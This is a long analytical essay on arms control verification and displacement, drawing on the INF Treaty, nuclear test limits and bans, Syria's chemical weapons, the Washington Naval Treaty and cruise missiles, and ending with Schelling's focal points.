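Nitze's test does not require inspectors to find every violation. Perkovich and Acton (2009), in *Abolishing Nuclear Weapons*, put the threshold of military significance for the SS-20 at about 50 missiles, which could have carried 150 warheads. The United States inspected enough to assure itself that fewer than 50 remained. Ruling out the last few would have taken more inspections and more money. Hafemeister, in *Summing Up*, counts 10,779 Soviet warheads on long-range missiles and bombers in September 1990, so another 150 would have added only 1.4%. Many of those long-range weapons could also have hit Western Europe.

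Inspectors' job gets much harder as the smallest hidden stock that matters shrinks. Suppose they want a 90% chance of finding at least one hidden missile and are equally likely to find each one. If the smallest stock that matters is 50 missiles, a 4.5% chance per missile is enough. If it is ten, they need 21%, and if it is one, they need 90%.

Baker's addition deals with violations far below any such threshold, and several occurred under the INF Treaty. The Soviets moved missiles on their launchers nearly 200 times when the treaty did not allow it. Inspectors found two SS-12s at a base from which the Soviets should have removed them. Some SS-20s briefly stood just outside the boundaries of the sites where the Soviets were to destroy them, and the two sides redrew the boundaries. The American government listed six violations of this kind, including the dispute over the X-ray machine at Votkinsk.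 Hafemeister judged that none was militarily significant and blamed most of them on Soviet sloppiness and disagreements about procedure.

The Senate had asked the president to compare the military significance of Soviet violations with that of Soviet compliance. The report it received in March 1993 covered the INF Treaty's overall balance in one sentence, and Hafemeister notes that the executive branch had dropped "military significance" from the title. The report did discuss the SS-23s in Eastern Europe, which are harder to dismiss. There were 72 of them, more than the 50 missiles that defined a significant violation for the SS-20, but that threshold need not apply because the SS-23 had a shorter range and fewer warheads. American negotiators had never asked whether the Soviets had supplied missiles to their allies, partly because they did not want to discuss the West German Pershings.

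### The argument over the SS-20 count

In the winter of 1988, opponents of the INF Treaty doubted that the 650 SS-20 missiles Moscow had declared were all it had. Peter Samuel of the *New York City Tribune*, whose article is in a CIA file on the hearings, reported that American intelligence agencies disagreed widely about the true number.

| Source of the estimate | SS-20s | Implied hidden missiles | Warheads on them |
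|---|---|---|---|
| CIA and State Department, after the Soviet declaration | 700 | 50 | 150 |
| Draft of the agencies' joint annual estimate | 950 | 300 | 900 |
| Defense Intelligence Agency (the Pentagon's) | 1,000 to 1,200 | 350 to 550 | 1,050 to 1,650 |

The Soviet declaration embarrassed the CIA and the State Department, which had estimated only 550 to 600 missiles the year before. The agencies knew the number of launchers much more accurately than the number of spare missiles. The Pentagon assumed at least one spare for each launcher, and some of its analysts saw signs of five missiles per launcher, which would have meant more than 2,000. Samuel's unnamed sources told him that the defence secretary, Frank Carlucci, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs had pressed the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency to lower his figure, and that he had refused.

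The CIA's estimate put the hidden force right at the 50-missile threshold. The Pentagon's put it at seven to eleven times that number, and 1,650 extra warheads would have been about 15% of the Soviet strategic total. If the Pentagon was right, the treaty's supporters could not dismiss the hidden force as too small to matter. They had to rely instead on Nitze's argument, which Carlucci repeated to senators, that the force would decay without flight tests.

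The other defence came, unintentionally, from a critic of the treaty, General Bernard Rogers, who had commanded NATO's forces until 1987. The CIA's *SS-20 Production Estimate* (1988) reproduces an essay in which he complained that the Soviets were giving up only about 3% of their warheads, and that nearly all the rest could strike Western Europe if Moscow wished. Rogers thought this showed how little the treaty achieved. It also shows how little Moscow stood to gain from hiding SS-20s, since it could legally aim other missiles at the same targets.

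The Soviet Union destroyed 654 SS-20s, and no hidden ones have publicly come to light. This is fairly good evidence for the lower estimates, because the Soviet collapse in 1991 left former SS-20 bases in newly independent countries with little reason to keep Moscow's secrets. Senators did not have this evidence when they voted in 1988.

### Testing under a limit of 150 kilotons

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1974 to cap the size of underground nuclear tests, and the United States and Russia signed a complete ban in 1996. Testing therefore allows a comparison of the two approaches. The cap was 150 kilotons, the energy of 150,000 tons of TNT. Since the cap allowed tests, foreign governments could usually tell when the Soviets had held one, but they had to work out its size from the seismic waves.

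An explosion's seismic magnitude rises with the logarithm of its yield, but the relation depends on the rock. For the Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk, seismologists have used magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y, where Y is the yield in kilotons and the logarithm is base 10. A formula for the Nevada site is 3.92 + 0.81 log Y. The earth beneath Nevada is hotter and absorbs more of the waves, so the same explosion produces a lower magnitude there. A 150-kiloton test would register about 6.1 at Semipalatinsk and 5.7 in Nevada.

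An analyst who applied the Nevada formula to a legal Soviet test of 150 kilotons would therefore estimate about 470 kilotons. An analyst who corrected for only half the difference would still estimate about 260. Even with the right formula, an error of 0.1 in the magnitude would change the estimate from 150 kilotons to 110 or 204.

US officials argued about this correction for years. Hafemeister, who led the State Department's technical work on testing in 1987, recalls that the agencies split three to three on whether the Soviets had probably broken the limit. The arms control agency, the Joint Chiefs and the defence secretary's office thought they had, while the State Department, the Energy Department and the CIA disagreed. Reagan sided with the accusers. President George H. W. Bush withdrew the charge in 1990, after the cable measurements at Semipalatinsk showed that the correction had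 been much too small.

Hafemeister believes that politics shaped the 1987 decision, because an accusation of cheating relieved the pressure on Washington to join Gorbachev in stopping tests altogether. He says the geophysicists Jack Evernden and Lynn Sykes had already worked out a larger correction, and that settling the matter should not have required a joint experiment. He was on the losing side of the decision, but the measurements support his view of the science.

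The dispute was more about Soviet honesty than military danger. A state learns little from a test at 170 kilotons that it could not learn from one at 150.

### Testing under a ban

In August 1995 France and the United States said they would seek a treaty that permitted no yield. The UN General Assembly approved the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in September 1996 by 158 votes to 3. It has never entered into force, because all 44 named states must ratify it first. The United States and China have signed but not ratified, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The treaty's organisation in Vienna nevertheless runs a worldwide network of stations that record seismic waves, sound and radioactive traces.

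When no yield is permitted, analysts need only show that a nuclear explosion took place, which removes the argument over whether a test exceeded 150 kilotons. When North Korea, which has not signed the treaty, held its first test in 2006, the monitoring network detected it although the yield was below one kiloton.

Smaller explosions are harder to detect. The network's designers aimed to detect explosions of one kiloton anywhere in the world, and the organisation now puts the threshold at about 500 tons, or less in some regions. A state could also muffle the seismic waves by setting off the device in a large underground cavity. In theory this could weaken the signal by a factor of about 70, making one kiloton look like about 14 tons. Digging such a cavity secretly and keeping radioactive gas from leaking out would be difficult, and a state doing it for the first time could not be sure it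 would work.

Whether undetectable tests matter depends on what a state could learn from them. Hafemeister notes that tests of hydrogen bombs would exceed one kiloton and be easy to detect. He also cites JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise the American government, which concluded in 1995 that tests below 500 tons would add only marginally to confidence in American weapons. Such tests might be more useful to China, which had held 45 tests by then, compared with 1,030 by the United States. A state with no experience of nuclear weapons can build a crude fission bomb without testing it, so even a perfectly monitored test ban would not prevent that.

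### What "zero" permits

The treaty bans any "nuclear explosion" without defining the term. The United States interprets this as forbidding any experiment that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction and allowing subcritical experiments, in which chemical explosives compress plutonium but the chain reaction dies out. Some experiments fall between these and a recognisable test, releasing nuclear energy equal to perhaps a few pounds of TNT. American scientists conducted some of these, with yields below one pound, during a testing pause from 1958 to 1961 and considered them consistent with the pause. Distant seismic stations could not detect experiments this small.

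American officials have long suspected that Russia and China apply a looser standard than zero yield. In May 2019 the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency said that Russia was "probably" not holding its testing pause to the zero-yield standard. Russia denied it, and the United States published no measurements.

In late October 2025, President Trump said he had ordered the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. His energy secretary said a few days later that the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. Vladimir Putin then asked his officials for proposals on preparing for Russian tests. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, describes Trump's order as a response to covert Russian tests and treats those tests as established fact.

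In February 2026 the State Department charged more specifically that China had held a nuclear test on 22 June 2020, had used muffling to hide it, and had prepared for tests with yields of hundreds of tons. An official later cited a magnitude 2.75 seismic signal, recorded in Kazakhstan, from the direction of China's test site at Lop Nor. China denied the charge. The test-ban organisation said that its station had recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart, far below the size it could confidently identify, and that it could not determine their cause from the data alone.

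The Semipalatinsk formula gives a yield of about 5 tons for magnitude 2.75, though it is only a rough guide for such a small event at a different site. If the explosion was muffled as much as possible, its yield could have been about 380 tons. The American claim is therefore physically possible, but a small earthquake could also have produced the signal. Once the treaty is in force, a party could request an inspection of the site. Until then, the United States and China are left arguing about what the signal was, much as Washington and Moscow once argued about how large a test had been.

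### Syria's chemical weapons

Nobody showed that a small hidden violation had done much harm in the missile and testing cases, but one did in Syria. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, weeks after a sarin attack near Damascus brought it close to American air strikes. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Foreign ships removed the last of them by June 2014, and by January 2016 the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons had confirmed the destruction of everything Syria had declared.

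The organisation's inspectors doubted the declaration almost from the start. They found traces of nerve agents that Syria had not declared, and the Syrian government repeatedly amended its account. Of the 26 problems that inspectors raised, 19 were still unresolved in late 2024. In April 2017 a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun killed more than 80 people. Investigators from the United Nations and the organisation blamed the Syrian government and found that the sarin had probably been made with a precursor from its original stockpile. A year later a chlorine attack killed 43 people in Douma, and the organisation's investigators blamed the government for that attack too.

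The two attacks point to different weaknesses in the ban. Syria could legally own chlorine, an ordinary industrial chemical, so it needed no hidden stock to break the ban by using chlorine in a weapon. The sarin attack shows that Syria had kept or remade something it should have given up.

After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, the new authorities promised to cooperate and let inspectors in. In 2025 the organisation suspected that more than 100 sites might be connected to chemical weapons, whereas Assad's government had declared fewer than 30. Inspectors began visiting undeclared sites, taking samples and collecting documents. The number of sites is a poor guide to how much agent was left, because some may have been offices or empty stores. But the gap suggests that the declaration was far from complete. As with the SS-23s, outsiders could investigate properly only after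 a government had fallen.

Inspection partly worked, because the inspectors knew that something was missing, but they could not find it or make Syria hand it over. The missing part may also have been a small share of the whole. One percent of 1,300 tonnes is 13 tonnes, which would have little effect on an army with gas masks and protective suits, but the people of Khan Shaykhun had neither. A threshold of military significance calculated for one army may be far too high for someone else. Ford similarly asks how few nuclear weapons would threaten a country as small as Israel. The Soviet Union also kept up a secret biological weapons programme after joining the treaty that banned it.

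### The last nuclear weapons

A ban on all nuclear weapons is the hardest case for inspection. Perkovich and Acton trace the argument to Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, who pointed out in 1961 that smaller hidden stocks matter as legal arsenals shrink. Inspection therefore has to increase as the parties approach zero.

Warheads are small, and current sensors can detect shielded nuclear material only from very close by, according to Ford. The nuclear states may not know exactly how much material they have made. In 1996 the United States reported a gap of 2.8 tonnes between the plutonium in its records and the plutonium it could measure. Bad bookkeeping and material lost in waste probably explain most of the gap. But at 4 kg a bomb, 2.8 tonnes would be enough for 700 weapons, and an inspector could not easily tell such errors and losses from a hidden stock. A National Academy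 of Sciences committee that favoured working towards a prohibition accepted in *The Future of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy* (1997) that no technical system could rule out a few "bombs in the basement".

Charles Glaser, an American political scientist, argued against disarmament in *The Flawed Case for Nuclear Disarmament* (1998). When arsenals are large, a good deal of cheating matters little, because a rival with a few extra warheads still faces retaliation. In a disarmed world a modest violation could be decisive, and the danger would be greatest when relations between the major powers were already worsening.

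In *A World Without Nuclear Weapons?* (2009), the economist Thomas Schelling worried more about a race to build new bombs than about hidden ones. He expected a dozen or so countries to keep plans to rebuild their arsenals at short notice and to attack one another's nuclear plants. In any serious crisis, each would fear that another had already started rebuilding, and the first to get a few weapons might use them to stop the others.

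The committee saw the ability to rebuild as a safeguard. A state would have less reason to cheat if its advantage would last only until its rivals had rebuilt, and no state would need to hide a few bombs as insurance. But the committee also saw that permitted preparations would help a cheater and hide what it was doing, as legal activity does under a ceiling. Much depends on how fast each state can rebuild. If every state needs a year, there is time to negotiate, inspect or impose sanctions. If one needs weeks and the others need months, Schelling's fear looks justified, and a hidden stock gives its owner that kind of lead.

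In *Verifying a Prohibition on Nuclear Weapons*, Fetter and Oelrich doubt that a handful of hidden bombs would be worth much. A cheater would need dozens to stop a conventional counterattack or to prevent other states from rebuilding their own, and more to allow for failures and losses. Fetter and Oelrich therefore put a militarily significant violation at several dozen to a hundred weapons. The cheater also could not threaten anyone without revealing that it had the weapons, and they estimate that other states would then rebuild theirs within six months to two years.

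Fetter and Oelrich support this with about 50 crises between 1945 and 2005 in which only one side had nuclear weapons. The nuclear side got its way in about three-quarters of them, but its conventional superiority was enough to explain every success except the Berlin crisis of 1948. Nuclear states also lost wars to non-nuclear opponents, as the United States did in Vietnam. This is decent evidence that nuclear threats are hard to use, though the two admit that the record leaves out any crises that nuclear weapons prevented. The nuclear states in these crises also had other reasons for restraint, including the reactions of other nuclear powers, which a cheater in a disarmed world would not face at first.

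The other replies concern the politics of getting to zero. Wiesner's argument assumes that states distrust one another as much at the end of disarmament as at the beginning. Fetter has suggested that inspections might need to be strictest at around 100 warheads, after which a clean record could give the parties enough confidence to give up the rest. Perkovich and Acton find some support for this idea in the INF Treaty, which let its inspections lapse after thirteen years although the ban had no end date. But after those inspections ended in 2001, Russia began flight-testing the 9M729 in 2008, according to the United States. Visits limited to old INF sites might not have caught it, but thirteen years of successful inspections still did not guarantee that Russia would go on complying.

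Perkovich and Acton also argue that better enforcement could make up for imperfect inspection. Fetter and Oelrich argue that the risk of cheating has to be weighed against the risks of keeping nuclear weapons, such as accidents and theft. I find the second argument stronger, because Syria shows how hard it is to enforce a ban when inspectors know something is missing but cannot locate it. A nuclear ban could be worth having even if some cheating were possible, as long as states judged the remaining danger smaller than the present one.

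The nuclear states could also stop at a low ceiling. If each kept 200 warheads, Ford's 16 hidden ones would add 8% to one arsenal, and the others could still retaliate. Perkovich and Acton thought the nuclear states might well prefer such a ceiling to the added risks of zero. They were less sure that states without nuclear weapons would agree to stricter rules for themselves in return.

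## Displacement into weapons the agreement leaves free

A state that obeys an arms control treaty still has the engineers, money and targets it had before. Because building the limited weapon would break the agreement, the state buys the nearest legal substitute. This movement of money, designs and missions from a limited weapon into one the agreement leaves free is called displacement. It involves no cheating, so inspectors cannot stop it.

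A cap on missiles usually steers spending into improving the missiles a state keeps, whereas a ban steers it into other weapons. The strength of a missile force is roughly the number of missiles multiplied by what each one can do. Under a cap of 1,000, a state can still double that strength by doubling the power of each missile. Under a ban the number is zero, so a better missile adds nothing, and the money has to go into another category of weapon.

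### Warheads under SALT I

SALT I's caps on silos and submarine tubes left both sides free to add warheads and bombers, as the Arms Control Association points out. The agreement also let them modernise the missiles they kept. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks SALT I SALT II*, they agreed only that modernisation would not enlarge the silos significantly, meaning by more than 10 to 15%.

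Time's *Arming to Disarm in the Age of Detente* reported that by 1975 half of the American land-based missiles would carry three independently targeted warheads. That alone would raise the number of land-based missile warheads from 1,054 to about 2,100 without any new silos. The Navy gained more by refitting 31 of its 41 missile submarines with Poseidon, a new missile that usually carried ten warheads. With 16 missiles on each submarine, that made 4,960 warheads on 496 missiles. Altogether, the number of targets that the 1,710 American missiles could hit rose from about 1,710 to about 7,200.

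The Soviet Union followed a few years later. By the mid-1980s it had 818 silos holding missile types with several warheads: 308 SS-18s with ten each, 360 SS-19s with six and 150 SS-17s with four. That comes to 5,840 warheads, about seven per silo.

This kind of improvement made a surprise attack more tempting. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to be fairly sure of destroying one silo. With one warhead per missile, an attacker who fires everything destroys 500 silos and has nothing left, while the victim still has 500 missiles. With ten warheads per missile, the attacker can destroy all 1,000 silos with 200 missiles and keep 800 in reserve. The number of missiles is the same in both cases, so a cap on launchers does not prevent the change.

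It is less clear that the cap caused the shift to multiple warheads. The Federation of American Scientists' page *SALT 1* notes that the United States had not added to its strategic missiles since 1967, five years before the agreement, and was already fitting them with multiple warheads. The encyclopedia article *SALT Treaties* attributes the shift to a delay in the talks. They were due to open in the autumn of 1968 but began a year later, and in the meantime the United States successfully tested its new warheads. Its negotiators then had little wish to give up a technology in which the country was five years ahead.

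The cap had more effect on the Soviet Union, which had been adding about 200 land-based missiles a year until the agreement stopped it. After 1972 it could improve that force but not enlarge it. It would surely have built missiles with multiple warheads anyway, but without the cap it might also have built more silos.

Negotiators of later agreements tried to close the gap. SALT II froze the number of warheads on each existing type of missile. START I counted warheads, but its rules for bombers deliberately created a new gap. *Monitoring Limits on Sea-Launched Cruise Missiles* (1992), a report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, explains that a bomber carrying only bombs and short-range missiles counted as one warhead, however many it carried. A bomber with 16 bombs therefore used up one-sixteenth as much of the limit as a missile with 16 warheads. By counting slow weapons less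 heavily than fast ones, the negotiators encouraged displacement in the direction they preferred.

### Treaty cruisers

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the five main naval powers' battleships to 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. The parties also agreed to build no new battleships for ten years, with a few exceptions. The treaty limited each cruiser, the next size of warship down, to 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns, but it did not limit how many cruisers a navy could have.

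The 10,000-ton limit was about twice the size of a typical First World War cruiser. It was set that high partly because Britain wanted to keep its Hawkins class, a few unusually large cruisers it was already building. Navies soon treated the maximum as the standard, because a smaller ship might meet a full-sized enemy. Under the Washington rules the five powers built 59 cruisers with eight-inch guns: 18 American, 15 British and Australian, 12 Japanese, 7 French and 7 Italian. Most were close to the limit, and several Italian and Japanese ships secretly exceeded it.

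A conference in Geneva in 1927 failed to agree on cruiser numbers. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 capped cruisers with eight-inch guns at 18 for the United States, 15 for Britain and 12 for Japan. Japan and the United States then designed cruisers of about the same size as these, but with fifteen guns of roughly six inches. Japan built its ships so that it could change the guns, and by 1940, after leaving the treaties, it had rearmed them with eight-inch guns.

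Although the treaty only capped battleships, much of the competition moved into another category, as it would under a ban. The likely reason is the ten-year building holiday, which came close to a ban for shipyards because navies could order almost no new battleships. Navies could still improve their old ones, and the treaty let them add up to 3,000 tons to each for protection against aircraft and submarines.

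### What was already at sea in 1987

When the INF Treaty banned ground-launched missiles, officials and critics expected both sides to move the same weapons onto ships and aircraft. The Los Angeles Times' *Treaty to Bring Pressure for New NATO Arms* reported in September 1987 that American and NATO officials foresaw pressure for more air- and sea-launched cruise missiles. To judge whether this happened, it helps to separate weapons that governments had already planned from any that the ban prompted. Most of the dates in the table come from OTA and from Arkin and colleagues.

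| Weapon | Before the treaty | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| American nuclear Tomahawks on ships and submarines | In service since the mid-1980s | Withdrawn from 1991, later retired |
| Soviet SS-N-21 nuclear cruise missile | Nearly ready for deployment | In service on a few submarines; Gorbachev promised to withdraw it in 1991 |
| F-16 and Tornado aircraft able to carry nuclear bombs | Already replacing older aircraft in Europe | Replacement continued |
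| F-15E, a longer-range American bomber | Due in Europe in 1992 | Arrived in 1992 |
| New nuclear missile for NATO aircraft | Studied from 1979; NATO agreed to develop it in 1983 | Cancelled in 1991 |
| Replacement for Lance, a short-range nuclear missile | In development since at least 1978 | Cancelled in 1990 |

None of these programmes began because of the ban. The Soviet SS-N-21 comes closest to a direct substitute because it was the naval version of the SSC-X-4, which the treaty eliminated. But both missiles were in development before the treaty.

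The same goes for missiles on aircraft. *Nuclear weapons*, a survey of the world's arsenals in 1987, counts about 1,250 new strategic weapons deployed that year, almost 700 of them American. That was more than 60% of the 1,991 warheads that Arkin and colleagues attribute to the INF missiles. But the new weapons came from older programmes, and many replaced weapons that were going out of service, so the comparison does not show that the treaty was futile. The American total included the last 90 air-launched cruise missiles of the existing programme, which was therefore ending when displacement should have expanded it.

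The number of conventional missiles at sea did grow. OTA reports that by about 1990 the United States had 975 conventional Tomahawks for attacking targets on land and 527 for attacking ships. It could fire Tomahawks from 35 surface ships and 55 submarines, and planned to expand to 99 surface ships and about 90 submarines. The Navy had wanted this force anyway. The ban did leave the U.S. Army and Air Force without a ground-launched equivalent, which annoyed some people at the time. The Los Angeles Times opinion article *Cruise Missile Ban Skews Ground Forces' Balance* argued that NATO's future defence depended on conventional ground-launched cruise missiles much more than the Soviet Union's did. It also warned that Moscow might stockpile the banned missiles and call them naval ones.

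### NATO's plans to compensate

Even before the INF missiles left, the United States was reducing its nuclear warheads in Europe. Arkin and colleagues counted about 4,300 at the end of 1987 and expected about 3,250 by 1992, including 1,400 aircraft bombs. NATO had planned its new weapons in 1983, when ministers agreed to cut the total and improve what remained, so its military planners could present old requests as a response to the treaty. The American ambassador to NATO, Alton Keel, denied that the alliance was compensating for anything.

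The treaty did prompt a few proposals. The U.S. Air Force considered bringing the F-15E to Europe as early as 1989, three years ahead of schedule, to cover the missiles' former targets. Others proposed sending more F-111 bombers to Britain, an option that the British defence secretary, George Younger, reportedly favoured. In the House of Commons in November 1987, the opposition spokesman Denzil Davies hoped to hear "no more nonsense about compensatory adjustments", and Younger denied having talked nonsense about them (Hansard 1987).

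Putting more weapons at sea looked easier, because no European voter would have to live next to them. NATO could already draw on over 2,000 American nuclear weapons stationed outside Europe, including about 400 warheads on submarine missiles in the Mediterranean and 360 bombs on aircraft carriers. Harold Brown, a former defence secretary, suggested converting old ballistic missile submarines to carry cruise missiles. Arkin and colleagues saw a problem for NATO, which had said for years that it needed missiles on European soil to show that the United States would fight for its allies. If submarines could show this instead, the case for keeping the other nuclear weapons in Europe became weaker too.

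New land-based weapons faced a different obstacle, West German reluctance. The Lance missile could reach only about 75 miles, so West Germans noticed that it would explode in East or West Germany, and Bonn wanted to negotiate about such missiles before replacing them. According to the Los Angeles Times, some officials feared that large new deployments would look like a way around the treaty and bring back the protests of 1983. Public attention to the ban made some substitutes harder to buy.

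NATO bought very little of this. President George H. W. Bush cancelled the Lance replacement and a new nuclear artillery shell in 1990. In September 1991 he cancelled the new missile for aircraft and ordered home all the nuclear artillery shells and Lance warheads, and NATO then cut its bombs by about half. These decisions came mainly because Soviet power in Eastern Europe had collapsed, so they are weak evidence of how much NATO would have bought if the Cold War had continued. The United States took up Brown's idea in another form after 2000, when it converted four ballistic missile submarines to carry up to 154 conventional Tomahawks each.

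### Why the missiles at sea escaped

The Soviet Union tried to include sea-launched cruise missiles in START. The United States refused, saying nobody could verify a limit on them. OTA examined the claim in detail and found much of it justified.

The INF Treaty's inspectors could monitor Votkinsk because a ballistic missile has to pass through a final assembly plant, where workers join its first stage to the upper ones. OTA calls such places choke points, and it found none for sea-launched cruise missiles. These missiles are small enough to build in a factory that looks like any other light industrial plant, and workers could attach the warhead in almost any secure building. A crane can load them from a pier onto a ship. A state can also test them out of view of satellites, for instance by flying them around a racetrack-shaped course instead of in a straight line to full range.

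Ground-launched cruise missiles have no choke point either, but the INF Treaty banned them, both nuclear and conventional, along with their launchers, so a single launcher was evidence of a violation. The U.S. Navy would not give up its conventional Tomahawks, so any limit at sea would have covered only the nuclear version and left the factories, flight tests, launchers and crews legal.

Inspectors could have told nuclear missiles from conventional ones with radiation detectors. In an experiment aboard the Soviet cruiser *Slava*, American scientists easily detected a nuclear warhead inside its launch tube, and calculated that they could have done so from four or five metres away. But a warhead deeper in the ship, behind layers of steel, would be harder to find. The U.S. Navy also objected to having Soviet inspectors on board, where they might learn how its submarines stay quiet. Inspections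 would have ended its policy of never saying which ships carried nuclear weapons. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that inspections could force a cheater to use secret facilities but could not find a hidden stockpile or a small number of illegal missiles on ships.

The two governments settled for a much weaker political commitment outside START. In 1990 they agreed to declare each year how many nuclear sea-launched missiles with ranges above 600 km they planned to deploy, and to stay below 880, which was more than the United States intended to deploy. In September 1991, Bush withdrew all nuclear Tomahawks from ships and submarines without asking for any way to check that the Soviets did the same. A week later, Gorbachev promised to withdraw the Soviet missiles. The administration had rejected a treaty on these missiles because it could not verify one, but it accepted this unverified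 promise because by then it worried more about who would control Soviet nuclear weapons than about a few hidden ones. Thielmann wrote in 2017 that Russia was believed to be still deploying nuclear cruise missiles on submarines and surface ships despite the promise.

### Kalibr and Iskander

OTA predicted that the success of conventional Tomahawks in the 1991 Gulf War might lead other countries to build similar weapons. Russia did so with Kalibr, a family of cruise missiles for ships and submarines. On 7 October 2015, four Russian warships in the Caspian Sea fired 26 of them at targets in Syria about 1,500 km away. Three of the ships were corvettes of about 950 tons, small enough to sail Russia's rivers and canals, and each could carry eight missiles. From inland waters, such a ship can threaten much the same area as a banned truck-mounted missile stationed nearby.

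Kalibr had Soviet origins, and Russia wanted a counterpart to the Tomahawk with or without the INF Treaty. The ban probably affected where Russia put the missiles more than whether it built them. Many Western analysts think the disputed 9M729 is related to Kalibr. If they are right, the legal substitute helped Russia return to the banned weapon.

The clearest case of a weapon prompted by the ban is Iskander, a Russian ballistic missile. The treaty eliminated the SS-23, which the Soviets had counted as having a range under 500 km, and the same design bureau began work on Iskander soon afterwards. Russia gives Iskander's range as just under 500 km. By 2017 it had deployed the missile in Kaliningrad, its territory between Poland and Lithuania, from which it can reach a large part of Poland. Thielmann notes that this broke no rule. Iskander does the SS-23's job almost as well but cannot replace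 the longer-range SS-20, so displacement just below the threshold restored only the capability at the bottom of the banned range.

Countries can also fill the gap left by a ban with technology that hardly existed when the treaty was negotiated. In 2014 Russia complained that American armed drones met the INF Treaty's definition of a ground-launched cruise missile. Both countries were developing such drones, and neither had much interest in banning them.

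### When the substitute is safer

Displacement defeats a ban if the substitute does the same job and is just as dangerous, without using too much money or other resources. Sea-launched cruise missiles could do much of the banned weapons' job, and OTA put the average price of replacing a Tomahawk at only about $1.3 million. But space on ships was scarce, and a launch tube holding a nuclear missile could not hold a conventional one, which the Navy would probably use. This helps explain why the number of nuclear cruise missiles at sea stayed fairly small.

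The substitute was also much slower. The Pershing II could fly 1,800 km in 15 to 20 minutes, according to *Controversies Over the Double Zero Option*, Geiger's study of West German politics during the INF talks. OTA's figure for a cruise missile is about an hour per 500 miles, so 1,800 km would take more than two hours. That gives a government time to check whether an alarm is false. General Rogers, who otherwise disliked the treaty, acknowledged this advantage of removing ballistic missiles. He told Congress that neither side can be sure its aircraft will get through, and that either side can call them back if it has made a mistake.

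Strategists defended mobile missiles by arguing that weapons an enemy cannot find are good for stability, and the same argument applies to submarines. Linton Brooks, a naval officer on the National Security Council staff, made that argument for nuclear Tomahawks in the winter of 1988–89. He wrote that an enemy could not target them in a first strike and that they were too slow for the United States to use in one.

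However, a slow missile gives more warning only if it is detected. In 1992 the United States had no air defence designed to detect low-flying Soviet cruise missiles, so some analysts worried that quiet submarines could fire a few dozen at American command centres just before a larger attack. OTA thought this would need almost perfect surprise and timing, and pointed out that submarine-launched ballistic missiles could do the same from farther away with 15 minutes' warning or less. But the analysts had identified a real weakness, because a missile that takes an hour and arrives undetected gives less warning than one that takes 15 minutes and shows up on radar.

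The argument that the INF Treaty merely moved the threat is strongest for American cruise missiles, because the Navy kept a nearly identical weapon within reach of many of the same targets. Even so, the treaty removed the land-based missiles, which an attacker could have tried to destroy in their shelters, and left the sea-based ones, which were harder to find.

The Pershing II fits the opposite view best. It was fast and very accurate, and it could reach Soviet territory from West Germany. OTA notes that Soviet negotiators in the INF talks concentrated on it rather than on the slower cruise missile, which suggests they saw the same difference. But the gain did not last as long as the ban. From 1990, American submarines carried Trident II, a ballistic missile accurate enough to threaten hardened targets, and that programme also predated the treaty.

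The SS-20 is an intermediate case. As Rogers had complained, Moscow could aim other missiles at the same targets, and the Los Angeles Times reported in 1987 that Western officials feared both sides would enlarge their long-range forces to cover them. This was one reason Washington wanted a START agreement quickly. Once START I capped those forces, each warhead Moscow reserved for Europe left one fewer to aim at the United States. The cap therefore made it harder to replace the banned medium-range missiles with strategic ones, but sea-launched cruise missiles, which had no legal limit, could still take their place.

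### States outside the treaty

Neither a ceiling nor a ban can do much to restrain states that never sign. France kept 18 land-based missiles of the banned range until 1996. China, India, Pakistan, Iran, North Korea and Israel also had or developed such missiles. These states were mostly pursuing their own aims, so this was not strictly displacement, but the United States and Russia were giving up a weapon that others could go on building. Thielmann reports that many Russians thought the treaty unfair because their country, unlike the United States, had neighbours with nuclear missiles of this range.

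In 2007 the two governments proposed at the United Nations that other countries join the ban, but none of the main owners of such missiles did. Ten years later Admiral Harry Harris, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, told Congress that more than 90% of China's land-based missiles would have broken the treaty if China had been a party. When President Trump announced in October 2018 that the United States would leave, he cited China's missiles as well as Russia's violation.

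## Clear lines, and what happens when they are crossed

Supporters of class bans make a political argument as well as a technical one. They say that states find zero easier to respect than any other limit, because everyone knows where the line is and crossing it eventually becomes disgraceful. The INF Treaty fits this argument poorly, since Russia violated it and the United States withdrew from it. Their better examples come mostly from the history of poison gas.

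### A line both sides can find

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) asked how enemies manage to limit a war when they cannot negotiate. Each side has to guess where the other will stop, knowing that the other is guessing too, so they need a stopping place that stands out to both, which theorists call a focal point. In one of his examples, two parachutists land apart and have to find each other. If one idly remarked before the jump that he would head for the highest hill in sight, both will go there, even if the other hates climbing.

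The European powers refrained from using gas on the battlefield in the Second World War, largely without negotiating during the war. Schelling thought "no gas" was almost the only rule they could have reached this way. A rule allowing some gas would have raised the questions of how much, where and in what circumstances. Each side might have preferred a different answer, such as gas only against soldiers, only in defence, or only after a warning. Some of these rules might have been fairer, but neither side could be confident that the other would pick the same one, and a failed first attempt might have ruined the chance of any limit.

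Schelling concluded that a limit reached without full negotiation has to differ from the alternatives in kind, not just in degree. In the Korean War the line ran between atomic weapons and all others, and he doubted that the two sides could have settled on a maximum size for atomic bombs. The parties also have to accept whatever line is available, even if it favours one of them or inconveniences both. They may keep to it because they cannot be sure of finding another in time if they break it.

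This argument fits a war better than a treaty. SALT II's negotiators had years to agree on 2,250 launchers and to write down what counted as one, so nobody had to guess. Schelling believed that formal bargaining still depends partly on outcomes that stand out, but he did not claim that it depends on them as much as bargaining in war does. He also wrote that the theory could be used to decide where to look for a limit, but not to estimate how likely the two sides were to reach one.

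The legal scholar Thomas Franck applied a similar idea to written rules in *The Power of Legitimacy Among Nations* (1990). He argued that states often obey unenforced rules because they regard them as legitimate, and that a rule gains legitimacy when its text makes clear what it requires. A government can interpret a vague rule in a way that excuses what it wants to do.

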